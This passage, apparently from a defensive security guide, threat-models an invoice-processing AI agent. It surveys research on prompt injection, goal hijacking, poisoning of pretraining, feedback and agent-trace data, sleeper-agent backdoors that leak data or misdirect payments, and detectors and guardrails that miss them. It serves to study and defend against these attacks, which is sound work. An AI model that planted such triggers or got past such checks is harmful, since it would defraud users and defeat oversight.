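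MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) used ATLAS to study attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent. It drew the attacks as sequences of techniques and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. For the invoice agent, the edit to the ledger is a chokepoint. ATLAS is a poor guide to T8 because it catalogues adversaries' behaviour.

### The seven categories that Microsoft added

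Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failure modes is more useful for planning tests. Its red team, the staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, published the first version in April 2025, largely from interviews, joint threat modelling and early experience. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* gives four reasons for the 2026 revision:

- Open-source agents spread faster than security teams were ready for. An audit of OpenClaw soon after its launch in January 2026 identified 512 vulnerabilities, and its plugin marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins.
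- MCP became the usual way to connect models to tools, and software related to it accounted for 99 published vulnerabilities in 2025.
- Agents that operate a screen and mouse moved from research into ordinary use.
- The red team had spent a year attacking deployed agents, which confirmed some of its predictions and contradicted others.

The revision added seven categories:

- **Agentic supply chain compromise:** an outside component supplies text that changes the agent's behaviour, with no malicious program involved.
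- **Goal hijacking:** instructions that seem to serve the task redirect the agent to another goal.
- **Inter-agent trust escalation:** a compromised agent claims an identity or permissions that another agent doesn't verify.
- **Visual attacks on computer-use agents:** a screen or image carries instructions that people do not notice.
- **Session context contamination:** material from early in a session biases later steps, though no single step looks wrong.
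- **MCP and plugin abuse:** an attacker exploits tool descriptions, servers or the trust built into these protocols.
- **Capability or architecture disclosure:** the agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules that trigger human approval.

The last category matters to the invoice company. If the agent told a supplier that nobody reviews payments of €5,000 or less, anyone planning T4 would know what amount to put on the invoice. Session contamination also applies, because the agent reads several emails during one task. Inter-agent escalation does not, because the agent works alone. Visual attacks may still apply even though the agent does not operate a screen, since the PDF plugin may extract text that is too small for a person to see. The approver in T7 could then open the original invoice, find nothing odd and approve the payment.

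The categories overlap. T6 is both a supply-chain compromise and plugin abuse, so two matching categories may describe a single threat. The categories also come from systems that one company's red team examined, which may differ from an invoice agent with four guardrails and a mailbox. Microsoft presents the taxonomy as a threat-modelling tool rather than a compliance checklist.

### What researchers have documented so far

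The review by Truong-Le and colleagues is a wider check, because it draws on papers, security advisories and incident reports up to July 2026. They screened 186 sources and kept the 98 that described a concrete attack path, a security effect or a safeguard in enough technical detail. From these they extracted 284 distinct attacks and put each into one of eight classes:

| Class | What makes the attack work | Attacks | Sources |
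|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, MCP and action-layer attacks | The attacker manipulates the interface through which the agent finds or calls tools | 70 | 21 |
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | The agent treats outside content as instructions | 57 | 38 |
| Agent skills and supply-chain attacks | A reusable package, skill or dependency is compromised | 51 | 17 |
| Memory and retrieval poisoning | Hostile content waits in a store | 34 | 21 |
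| Computer-use and coding-agent attacks | The agent's ability to run code or operate a computer is the weak point | 24 | 10 |
| Backdoors | A trigger activates behaviour that someone planted earlier | 19 | 14 |
| Multi-agent attacks | One agent passes the compromise to another | 18 | 12 |
| Goal, task and planning manipulation | The attacker alters how the agent sets goals or divides up a task | 11 | 4 |

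A source can contribute to several classes, so the last column adds up to more than 98. A skill here is a packaged set of instructions and files that extends what an agent can do.

The last class points to a threat missing from the register, in which an attacker redirects a task through substeps that each look valid. For example, a supplier might ask the agent to update a contact name, then an address, then the bank details. T4 covers only an instruction hidden in one invoice, and a check on single steps could miss a request spread over three emails.

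These counts measure what researchers have written about, not how often attackers use these methods or how much harm results. The tool class is the largest partly because each of its sources yielded more distinct attacks, about 3.3 compared with 1.5 for prompt injection. Truong-Le and colleagues used seven families of search queries, and none was specifically about planning manipulation, which may be one reason that class is so small. They also concentrated more on how attacks activate in agents than on how training goes wrong, so a company that divided its effort according to this table would put too little into T1 and T3, the threats that begin with training data.

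The review is more useful for the way it pairs insertion points with activation conditions. The most relevant pairs, with the nearest match in the invoice system, are:

| Where the attacker inserts it | When it takes effect | Attacks | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description or schema | The agent selects or calls a tool | 33 | T6 |
| External content | The agent processes it, at once | 28 | T4 |
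| Skill package or file | Code runs or a program is built | 22 | Code in the PDF plugin |
| Tool output or resource | The agent processes it, at once | 18 | False text from the PDF plugin |
| Message between agents | One agent passes it to another | 16 | Does not apply |
| Input prompt or context | The agent processes it, at once | 14 | A hostile user's request |
| Model weights, adapter or template | A trigger matches | 13 | T1, T2 and T3 |
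| Skill package or file | Someone installs, loads or updates it | 11 | The plugin's automatic update |
| Path by which memory is written | The agent retrieves or recalls it | 10 | T5 |

An adapter is a small add-on to a model's weights, and a schema defines what input a tool accepts. T4 takes effect soon after insertion, so a check on incoming email happens at the right time. For T5, a check on the day of the payment would find a genuine invoice, and for T1 to T3, a model could pass every inspection that didn't include the trigger. Of the 34 memory and retrieval attacks, 31 took effect on retrieval or recall. All 19 backdoors activated on a trigger, but that figure is partly circular because attacks were classed as backdoors for having a trigger.

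T7 and T8 do not appear in the table. Truong-Le and colleagues discuss misleading approval requests as a weakness of defences, not as a class of attack, and they excluded ordinary model errors. The team would therefore not have found T8 from the 284 attacks.

### How much one analyst misses

Two people coded the 98 sources independently before anyone reconciled their results. One recorded 280 attacks and the other 251. Together they produced 367 distinct identifiers, but only 164, or 45%, appeared on both lists. Of the rest, 116 appeared only on the first coder's list and 87 only on the second's.

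Oversight accounts for only part of this gap. One coder may have recorded as two attacks what the other recorded as one, and the reconciled list has 284 entries, well below 367. Truong-Le and colleagues do not say how much of the gap came from splitting and merging and how much from missed attacks. The coders chose the same class for 79% of the shared attacks that both had classified. They disagreed, for example, about a backdoor that took effect while the agent was using a tool, which one coder called a tool attack and the other a backdoor. It was finally classified as a backdoor because the tool was only where the damage became visible.

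Listing threats to a live system differs from extracting attacks from papers, so the 45% won't apply directly. It is still a good reason for two people to draft the register separately. They should agree on the merging rule first, or they will spend the meeting arguing about rows that differ only in wording.

The overlap between their lists then gives a rough estimate of how many threats both analysts missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching animals twice and counting how many are caught both times. For example, if one analyst lists 12 threats, the other lists 10, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The two lists together contain 14, so at least one threat is probably still missing. The same calculation on the coders' raw lists gives about 428, but that is likely too high because every difference in how the coders split up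 threats counts as a miss.

The estimate assumes that the two analysts find threats independently. Two members of the finance team might both think of fake invoices and both forget the contractor, which would make the estimated total too low. A better pair would be someone from finance and the engineer who runs the fine-tuning server.

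## Where poisoned data can enter training

Threats T1, T2 and T3 in the invoice company's register differ in who could have planted the backdoor. To work out who had the chance, the analyst has to follow the model's training in order. Developers vary the recipe, but a model behind an agent may go through five stages:

| Stage | What the model learns from | Who can write to it | Usual checks | Who could notice poison |
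|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A huge collection of text, mostly from the web | Anyone who can publish on a page that a crawler visits | Automatic filters for language and quality | Website moderators, or a developer who traces the source of each page |
| Instruction tuning | Example requests with good answers | Staff, contractors, authors of public datasets | Filters and some human reading | Whoever reviews the examples |
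| Human feedback | People's judgements of the model's answers | Paid raters and, at some companies, ordinary users | Pooling many people's votes | Someone who compares votes across accounts |
| Reinforcement learning in task environments | Tasks that a program can score | Authors of the tasks, the environment and the scoring program | The program scores each answer | Someone who reads the tasks |
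| Fine-tuning on agent traces | Logs of completed tasks | Whoever collects or edits the logs, and outsiders whose text appears in them | Removal of failed tasks, sometimes a guardrail model | Someone who compares the logs with the originals |

Later stages of training use far less data than earlier ones. A pretraining dataset is too large for anyone to read in full, but four people could read the invoice company's 5,000 traces in under three weeks if they spent five minutes on each.

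### Pretraining on web text

Anyone can put text on the web, but a model won't necessarily learn from it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, complained that a vast literature on poisoning simply assumed that the attacker could modify the training data, and they described two ways an attacker could do this.

One way to poison training data is to target datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the content. When a domain name on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different content. An attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of either of two large image datasets for $60. Another way is to edit Wikipedia just before it publishes a snapshot, which it does on a predictable schedule. The snapshot keeps the malicious edit even if a volunteer reverts it on the site minutes later.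 Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, although bans and limits on editing would lower that figure.

The researchers did not poison any data, and they found no sign that anyone had exploited expired domains in the two datasets they checked. The maintainers of six datasets have since published hashes of their images, and a buyer can ask a developer to check images against them. This check also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals.

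Wikipedia makes up just 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open dataset for training language models. In July 2026, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined a route into the rest of the web: comments that an attacker posts on other people's pages. They estimated how often such a comment would reach a training dataset, in three steps:

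1. **Can outsiders post on the page?** They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4%.
2. **Does the comment survive conversion to plain text?** They replaced real comments in saved copies of pages with their own text, and 71.9% of these survived.
3. **Does the page survive filtering?** They applied Dolma 3's filters one after another. Rules on matters such as length and repetition passed 28.8% of pages, a language check passed 40.4% of those, and a quality score passed 47.1% of the rest. That left 5.5%.

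Multiplying 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5% gives 0.13%, about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) The filters evaluate whole pages, so a short comment can pass if the article above it is good enough.

An earlier study found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a simple backdoor. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get that many into the dataset, given a success rate of 0.13% per page. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

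The estimate is probably too high. It treats every page with comments as open to the attacker, but in the paper's breakdown by platform, only about 23% of such pages let people post without an account. Counting only those would lower the rate to about 0.03%. Spam filters and moderators would also stop some comments. Graf and colleagues could not measure how many because they posted nothing on live sites, to avoid harming anyone. They also tested only one set of filters, and large AI companies may use others.

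The same method ruled out online advertisements as a route. Among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, none contained a text advertisement, because the browser loads the advertisement after the page. An analyst can give advertisements low priority under T1. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training. In one test, claims in ordinary prose survived this rewriting 65% of the time, but the trigger phrase in one type of backdoor survived less than 7% of the time. Rewriting may therefore protect better against odd triggers than against false claims.

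An attacker who gets text into the training data still needs it to change the trained model's behaviour. Graf and colleagues trained small models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the weights), on data that included text favouring one brand over its rival. When the poisoned text made up 0.1% of the training text, the largest model preferred the favoured brand in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning on clean data, the difference fell to less than three percentage points. Comments on 0.13% of pages would also make up much less than 0.1% of the training text, since a 38-word comment is a small part of most pages.

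Other poisoned data has a more lasting effect. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. When the trigger was a kind of text that might occur naturally in the victim's files, their largest model (4 billion parameters) issued a harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string, the figure was 10.5%.

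Hu and colleagues put the poison directly into the dataset, so they measured its effect but not the difficulty of getting it there. Neither study tested one attack all the way from a web page to an agent's action. Together, they justify keeping T1 in the register and changing its activation condition. The company had assumed that an attacker would have to send an invoice containing the trigger, but an ordinary phrase in an honest supplier's invoice might also activate the backdoor.

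### Instruction tuning and human feedback

In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on example requests and answers. The developer chooses the contributors, so a stranger cannot add poisoned examples just by posting a comment. Poisoned examples can enter through public datasets and contractors. *GREAT* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which poisoned examples tied a trigger phrase to the behaviour an attacker wanted.

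Developers then train the model on people's judgements, often using a second model, called a reward model, that predicts which answers people will prefer. The main model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that attackers can poison either the preference data or the reward model, so the analyst should trace both. According to *GREAT*, poisoning 1–5% of the data was enough for the attack to work in several experiments, including one by Rando and Tramèr in which a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests in general.

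Poisoned data at this stage can do harm without creating a backdoor. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, cites a study in which subtle changes to preference data made models substantially more vulnerable to prompt injection. At the invoice company, such poisoning would make T4, the hidden instruction in an invoice, more likely to succeed without any trigger, so a search for triggers would not find the cause.

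Some companies also train on the votes ordinary users give to answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only type prompts and vote. The attacker cannot write the model's answers, but can prompt it to produce a false statement and then vote for that statement. They tested this attack on two models with 7 billion parameters each, and report that it could plant false facts, fake financial news and insecure programming habits.

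Their clearest figures come from an easier test, in which they wrote the poison directly into the data. When they poisoned 10% of 2,000 training examples, the model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice trials. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a routine test would have missed the change. One user of a large service would struggle to supply 10% of its feedback, although the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share. The attack also depends on the company training on votes without first removing suspicious ones. A buyer should ask whether the developer trains on users' votes and how it screens them.

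### Reinforcement learning in task environments

In this stage, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems, and a program rewards correct answers. An attacker can add poisoned tasks to the training data, although the stage can look hard to poison because no person votes on the answers. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added 200 poisoned tasks to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000, or about 2% on average, without changing the scoring program. They assume that a developer downloads a public dataset without knowing that an attacker has added to it.

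A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the poisoned maths set gave harmful answers 67% of the time when the trigger was present, compared with 16% for the same model trained on clean tasks. The two versions had almost identical maths scores, at 65.0% and 64.7%. The scoring program checked only whether the final answer was right, so someone would have had to read the tasks to detect what else the model was learning.

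Guo and colleagues measured harmful text, not harmful tool use, so their figures don't predict how often an agent would misdirect a payment. The entry point still applies to agents. For example, a developer might train an invoice agent in a simulated mailbox with emails from simulated suppliers, and whoever writes those emails can influence what the model learns.

### Fine-tuning on agent traces

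Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, give the most direct evidence for T2 and T3, because they poisoned agents and then counted harmful actions. They tested three threat models, meaning three sets of assumptions about what the attacker can do:

- **Poisoned fine-tuning data.** The attacker supplies some of the traces. In these, the agent sees a trigger and then takes a harmful action.
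- **A base model with a backdoor.** The attacker publishes a poisoned model, and a developer downloads it and fine-tunes it on clean data.
- **A poisoned environment.** The developer lets a strong "teacher" model carry out tasks, then trains a cheaper model on its logs. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or tool result that the teacher reads. If the teacher obeys, its mistake becomes a training example.

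The third attacker uses prompt injection instead of altering the dataset directly. An ordinary prompt injection affects one task, but in this attack the developer's own training process turns the injection into lasting behaviour.

Boisvert and colleagues used two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent handles simulated customer service requests with tools, and in WebArena it carries out tasks on websites. The harmful action was to send a user's confidential information to an outside server. They measured the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach their goal in a stated test, which here means the share of tasks in which the agent leaked the data:

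| What the attacker poisoned | τ-Bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | 97% leaked, with 2.5% of examples poisoned | 99% leaked, with 1% poisoned |
| Base model, then fine-tuned on clean data | Above 90% | 100% |
| Environment | 100%, with 5% poisoned | 92%, with 2.3% poisoned |

Boisvert and colleagues summarize these results more cautiously, as a leak rate above 80% from a small number of poisoned demonstrations. The rates apply when the trigger is present, so they are not the chance of a leak in ordinary use. To make the poisoned base models, they poisoned a much larger share of the examples, 50% for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena. That is realistic for an attacker who controls the whole model, but not for a contractor who hopes to go unnoticed.

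The poisoned agents also improved at their normal work. In the poisoned environment test on τ-Bench, fine-tuning raised the share of tasks completed from 23% to 44%. A buyer who tested only ordinary tasks would have concluded that the training had worked.

In the poisoned environment test, poisoned training made the attack much more reliable than prompt injection alone. The hidden instruction also served as the trigger, so it could have worked without any poisoning. To check this, Boisvert and colleagues tried the instruction on the cheaper model before fine-tuning. It worked in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks, compared with 100% and 92% after fine-tuning.

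#### Why the defences failed

Boisvert and colleagues ran the training data through four guardrail models, which flag harmful content. On the directly poisoned data, none caught more than 8% of the poisoned examples. The one that caught the most also flagged 52% of the clean τ-Bench examples, because customer service logs are full of addresses and card details.

One guardrail model, AprielGuard, did much better on the web data from the poisoned environment, catching 69% of the poisoned examples with no false alarms, but several hundred poisoned examples would have remained. On τ-Bench, the best of the four caught 21%, which would have left 158 of 200 poisoned examples. In the direct poisoning test, 100 poisoned examples were enough for a leak rate of 97%. Two guardrails that monitored the agent as it ran did little better, and the leak rate in the poisoned environment test stayed at about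 85% or higher.

Boisvert and colleagues blame judging each step in isolation. Sending customer data to another server may be legitimate or theft, depending on what the user asked for. The invoice company's input classifier has the same weakness if it receives an email without the clerk's goal.

Boisvert and colleagues also tried Watch the Weights, a defence that looks for unusual patterns in how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. It flagged every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and every harmless WebArena task, so its alarms were useless. The defence learns what normal activity looks like from clean examples, and the examples used here differed from the real tasks. A company with thousands of genuine invoices might calibrate it better, though they did not test that.

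Detectors that look for odd behaviour in an agent's logs can also fail when the underlying model changes. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, trained detectors on logs from six models. They were 92.7% accurate on the model they were trained on and 49.2% accurate on the others, which is no better than chance. Sanna simulated poisoning by putting malicious examples in the model's context, not its weights, so the figures may not hold for real backdoors. They are still a reason to retest a detector whenever the company changes its model.

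#### What the attacker needs

The attacker in these experiments knows what the agent sees and which actions it can take, but needs no access to its weights or training settings. Depending on the threat model, the developer must also accept the attacker's traces, choose the attacker's model, or send its teacher to a page or tool that the attacker controls. The trigger must then appear again when the agent is in use.

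The agent also needs a way to send data out, and Boisvert and colleagues gave their web agent that ability. Blocking connections to unknown servers would stop this leak, but the researchers point out that an attacker could choose another action instead, such as sending the data through an approved email tool like the one the invoice agent has.

Most of the tests used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial models. Size alone didn't help, since a model with 32 billion parameters still leaked data in 99.7% of τ-Bench tasks. The kind of harm made more difference. When Boisvert and colleagues trained a web agent to go to an attacker's website instead of leaking data, the attack worked 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks, which someone would soon notice. Similarly, an invoice agent could leak contract prices unnoticed for months,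 while an unpaid supplier would eventually complain about a misdirected payment, though the money might be gone by then.

### What the invoice company can find out

The company can now fill in more of the three rows (details illustrative):

| | Who could write the poison | What research has shown | Evidence the company can obtain | What only the developer can know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1: poisoned web text | Anyone who can publish or comment on a page the publisher collected | A plausible route into the data and, in separate tests, harmful actions by small agents | Names, dates and hashes of the datasets, and a description of the filters | Which pages went into training and what the filters removed |
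| T2: a downloaded model with a backdoor | The publisher's staff and contractors, contributors to its later training data, or someone who replaces the files | Leak rates above 90% after clean fine-tuning | The publisher's hash, the names of earlier models, and an account of each training stage | The full training data and who had access to the weights |
| T3: poisoned traces | The data contractor, or suppliers through old emails | Leak rates of 97% or more with 1–2.5% of examples poisoned | The original emails and payment records, and the contractor's list of changes | Almost everything, but here the company is the developer |

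In T1, the publisher may know which page a comment came from without knowing who wrote it, and no supplier can close that gap. The company can learn more by choosing a model with published training data, such as Dolma 3. Graf and colleagues warn that this openness also lets attackers practise against the filters. But when the researchers tried this, revising the comments over several rounds did not significantly improve the comments' survival.

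For T2, the company depends mostly on the publisher's word, so it should put its questions in writing before it adopts a model:

- Which datasets did you use at each stage, and did you check their hashes?
- Did you train on web comments, users' votes or tasks from public collections?
- Did another model produce any of the traces, and which websites and tools did it use?
- Who could change the weights between the end of training and publication?
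- Will you tell us if you later find poisoned data?

A publisher that releases its model weights for free may not answer these questions. If it doesn't, the company should limit what the agent can do, because passing a capability test would not make up for the missing answers.

T3 is different because the company holds the evidence. Suppose the contractor poisoned 100 of the 5,000 traces, or 2%. A reviewer who read 200 at random would expect to see four of them, but might not recognise a harmless-looking trigger. Comparing every trace with the original email and payment record would reveal any action the contractor added, but not a fraud that fooled a clerk at the time, because the original record would contain the same wrong payment.

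The present traces record what clerks did, and a clerk is unlikely to obey instructions hidden in a PDF. If the company later retrains the model on the agent's own logs, it opens the poisoned environment route, because the agent might obey such instructions and its logs would record the result. For example, if a supplier's email misled the agent into making a payment in March, the log of that payment could become training data for the next model. Comparing the log with the original records would not reveal the problem, because the agent really did make the payment.

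## How much poison is needed, and whether it can be found or removed

The data contractor can edit all 5,000 of the invoice company's traces, while a web author can reach only a tiny part of a publisher's training text. The threat from the web author therefore depends on how much poison a backdoor requires. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. That would make larger models safer, because developers train them on more text and the attacker would have to write proportionally more. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens of poison.

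### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and trained every combination three times.

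The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers chose this behavior because they could measure it before a model had learned to follow instructions. They counted an attack as successful if it led to a rise of more than 50 in perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is.

With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. With 250, it worked at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not dilute the attack. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the shares are:

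- 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens of poison
- 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035% of the text for a model with 600 million parameters
- 420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016% of the text for a model with 13 billion

At the old figure of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 such documents to poison the largest model, roughly 600 times as many.

Souly and colleagues then tried a second behaviour, switching from English to German, on an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poison's share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more poisoned examples when many fell into the same batch, the group of examples processed before each update to the model's weights. Poison from the web would probably be spread too thinly for this to matter.

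The result is about dataset size and doesn't show that every kind of backdoor takes 250 documents. Producing gibberish is much simpler than choosing a payment tool and filling in a fraudster's account number, and the researchers leave open whether complex behaviours need more poison. They also tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest commercial models.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

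Fine-tuning is closer to the contractor's position. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger appeared. Varying the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Their fitted curve implies that the attack reaches 80% success with about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. They caution that other formulas would fit the same points.

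They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, mattered more than dataset size. Cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples required from 20 to 90.

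The invoice company could therefore make the contractor's job harder by training more gently, but 90 poisoned traces would still be under 2% of its 5,000. Adding clean traces would help even less. If the company doubled its dataset and the contractor still poisoned 100 traces, the poisoned share would fall from 2% to 1%, but the backdoor would probably work just as well. A similar number, 100 poisoned traces, was enough to produce the leaking agents in *Malice in Agentland*.

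### Whether later training removes a backdoor

A developer usually trains a model further after pretraining, and the invoice company trains it again, but this training may not remove poison. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). As Souly and colleagues summarise it, Hubinger's team fine-tuned backdoors into a model from Anthropic's Claude family, and the backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in larger models. The team planted the backdoors itself, after pretraining, so the experiment did not test whether an outsider could plant one through web text.

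Souly and colleagues found that their own backdoors were less durable. Further pretraining on clean text weakened the German backdoor slowly, and the speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Clean fine-tuning almost stopped a different backdoor, which unlocked harmful answers, from working, but only after 100,000 examples, 20 times the number of traces the invoice company has.

A simulated form of safety training worked faster. The researchers trained the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 of these examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%, and in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, 2,000 nearly eliminated it. However, the examples directly contradicted the backdoor's behavior, so a defender who doesn't know that behavior can't write them.

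#### A backdoor that survived clean training

The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned went through a more realistic sequence: pretraining on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poison, and then clean instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The table follows the 4-billion-parameter model through these stages, by the share of test prompts on which it issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts:

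| Trigger | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text that could occur naturally in the victim's files | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| A rare string | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The clean training made the backdoor more visible. The pretrained model rarely produced the harmful command because it had not yet learned the format in which an agent issues commands. A tester who examined only that model would have underestimated the danger.

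With the natural trigger, the finished agent issued the command in 50.9% of single attempts. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents did so at most 0.06% of the time, and their scores on ordinary tasks were close to those of clean agents. Larger models were more vulnerable. The 92.7% rate dropped to 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% at 0.6 billion. Results also varied between training runs, from 24% to 84% at 1.7 billion parameters.

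Hu and colleagues suggest that the poison survived because it had taught the models a false fact about which command to use in a given situation. The later training taught them to use a command line but did not correct this false fact. This would also explain why Souly and colleagues' simulated safety training worked better, since it directly contradicted the backdoor's behaviour.

These agents were trained on about 500,000 short poisoned documents (0.1% of the dataset), far more than 250. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% at the full dose in a comparable run. Those 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. Similar amounts of poison had very different effects, depending on how complex the behaviour was and how much training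 followed.

This changes the estimate for T1, the threat from poisoned web text. If 250 documents take about 6,300 web comments, 500,000 documents would take about 12.6 million, and moderators would be much more likely to notice a campaign of that size. T1 still belongs in the register, because Hu and colleagues tested the small doses only with the rare string, in one run per dose, and the natural trigger might need fewer than 500,000 documents.

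#### Removing a backdoor on purpose

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied a deliberate attempt at removal. Their defender has a model that may contain a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger, and proceeds in two steps:

1. Fine-tune a second backdoor into the model, with a trigger the defender has chosen.
2. Train the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, in the hope that the unknown backdoor disappears along with the known one.

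They ran 115 experiments on an agent with 8 billion parameters and backdoors that deleted files, changed passwords or transferred money. The first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Others survived fully or in part, and in some cases the original trigger set off the action the defender had just planted. After the second step, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. When the researchers planted two to four backdoors together, the first step erased only about 36% of them, but the second step still brought 19 of 21 below 5%.

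This result is compatible with that of Hu and colleagues, whose backdoor survived three stages of clean training intact, because ordinary training and deliberate unlearning are different treatments and the backdoors had different origins. Huang and colleagues planted theirs by fine-tuning, which corresponds to T3 and to some versions of T2. They did not test the method on a backdoor from pretraining, so it may not work against T1.

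To use the method, the invoice company would also have to plant a harmful backdoor in an agent that makes payments, then trust the second step to remove it. In 3 of the 40 runs, the added backdoor still worked 1–2% of the time after that step. The company could test for its own backdoor, but it could not confirm that the unknown one was gone because it would not know the trigger. The researchers could check for both because they had planted both.

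Deleting parts of the network is less reliable. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) removed half of certain components from backdoored models. The success rate of backdoors that suppressed refusals fell from about 21% to between 7% and 10%, and the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. But deleting 90% of those components strengthened a backdoor that made the model's tone negative, and the general knowledge score fell to the level of guessing.

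### Four ways to look for a backdoor

If removal is uncertain, the company would like to know whether there is anything to remove. Detection methods fall into four families, and the access each one requires often decides which of them a company can use:

| Family | What the defender does | Access required | Where the invoice company could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening data | Scores each training example and sets aside suspicious ones | The training data, and often a model for computing the scores | T3 |
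| Inspecting weights or activations | Looks for unusual patterns inside the model | The weights, and often a clean model or clean data for comparison | T1 to T3, since the model is open-weight |
| Searching for triggers | Tries many inputs to find one that unlocks a harmful behaviour | Many runs of the model and an idea of the behaviour; some methods also need the weights | T1 to T3, if the trigger is easy to guess |
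| Watching actions | Checks each tool call before it runs | Control over the agent's tools | All three, once the agent is in use |

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing an input. A customer who rents a closed model through a vendor's interface usually has no access to its activations, weights or training data, and so can use only the last family and parts of the third.

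#### Screening the training data

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores each training example by its gradient, the change that training on the example would make to the model's weights. It measures how evenly the gradient's strength is spread among its 16 strongest directions. A few directions dominate for a clean example because it mostly reinforces what the model already does, whereas the spread is more even for a poisoned example because it trains the model on both the ordinary task and the link to the trigger. The method sets aside the examples with the most even spread.

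It caught every poisoned example in the main tests, which covered four types of trigger and four question-answering datasets, but it also flagged many clean ones. On one dataset, where 10% of the examples were poisoned, the reported scores imply that it flagged 8–10% of the clean examples, which made up 42–47% of everything it flagged. If it flagged poisoned and clean traces at the same rates for the invoice company, and the contractor had poisoned 100 traces, a reviewer would receive about 540 traces, 100 of them poisoned. Reading them at five minutes each would take 45 hours.

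The rates may not hold for agent traces, because every poisoned answer in these tests ended by urging the reader to click on a malicious link, which looks out of place in an answer to a factual question. A poisoned invoice trace could end with a payment that looks like all the others except for a few digits in the account number. Zhao and colleagues did not test agent traces, and the guardrail models that Boisvert and colleagues tried on such traces missed most of the poison.

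#### Searching for triggers and inspecting the model

ToxScreen is a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, for testing detection methods. Hughes and colleagues assume that the defender has the weights and knows which harmful behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. The company is in a close to identical position with T2, the downloaded model.

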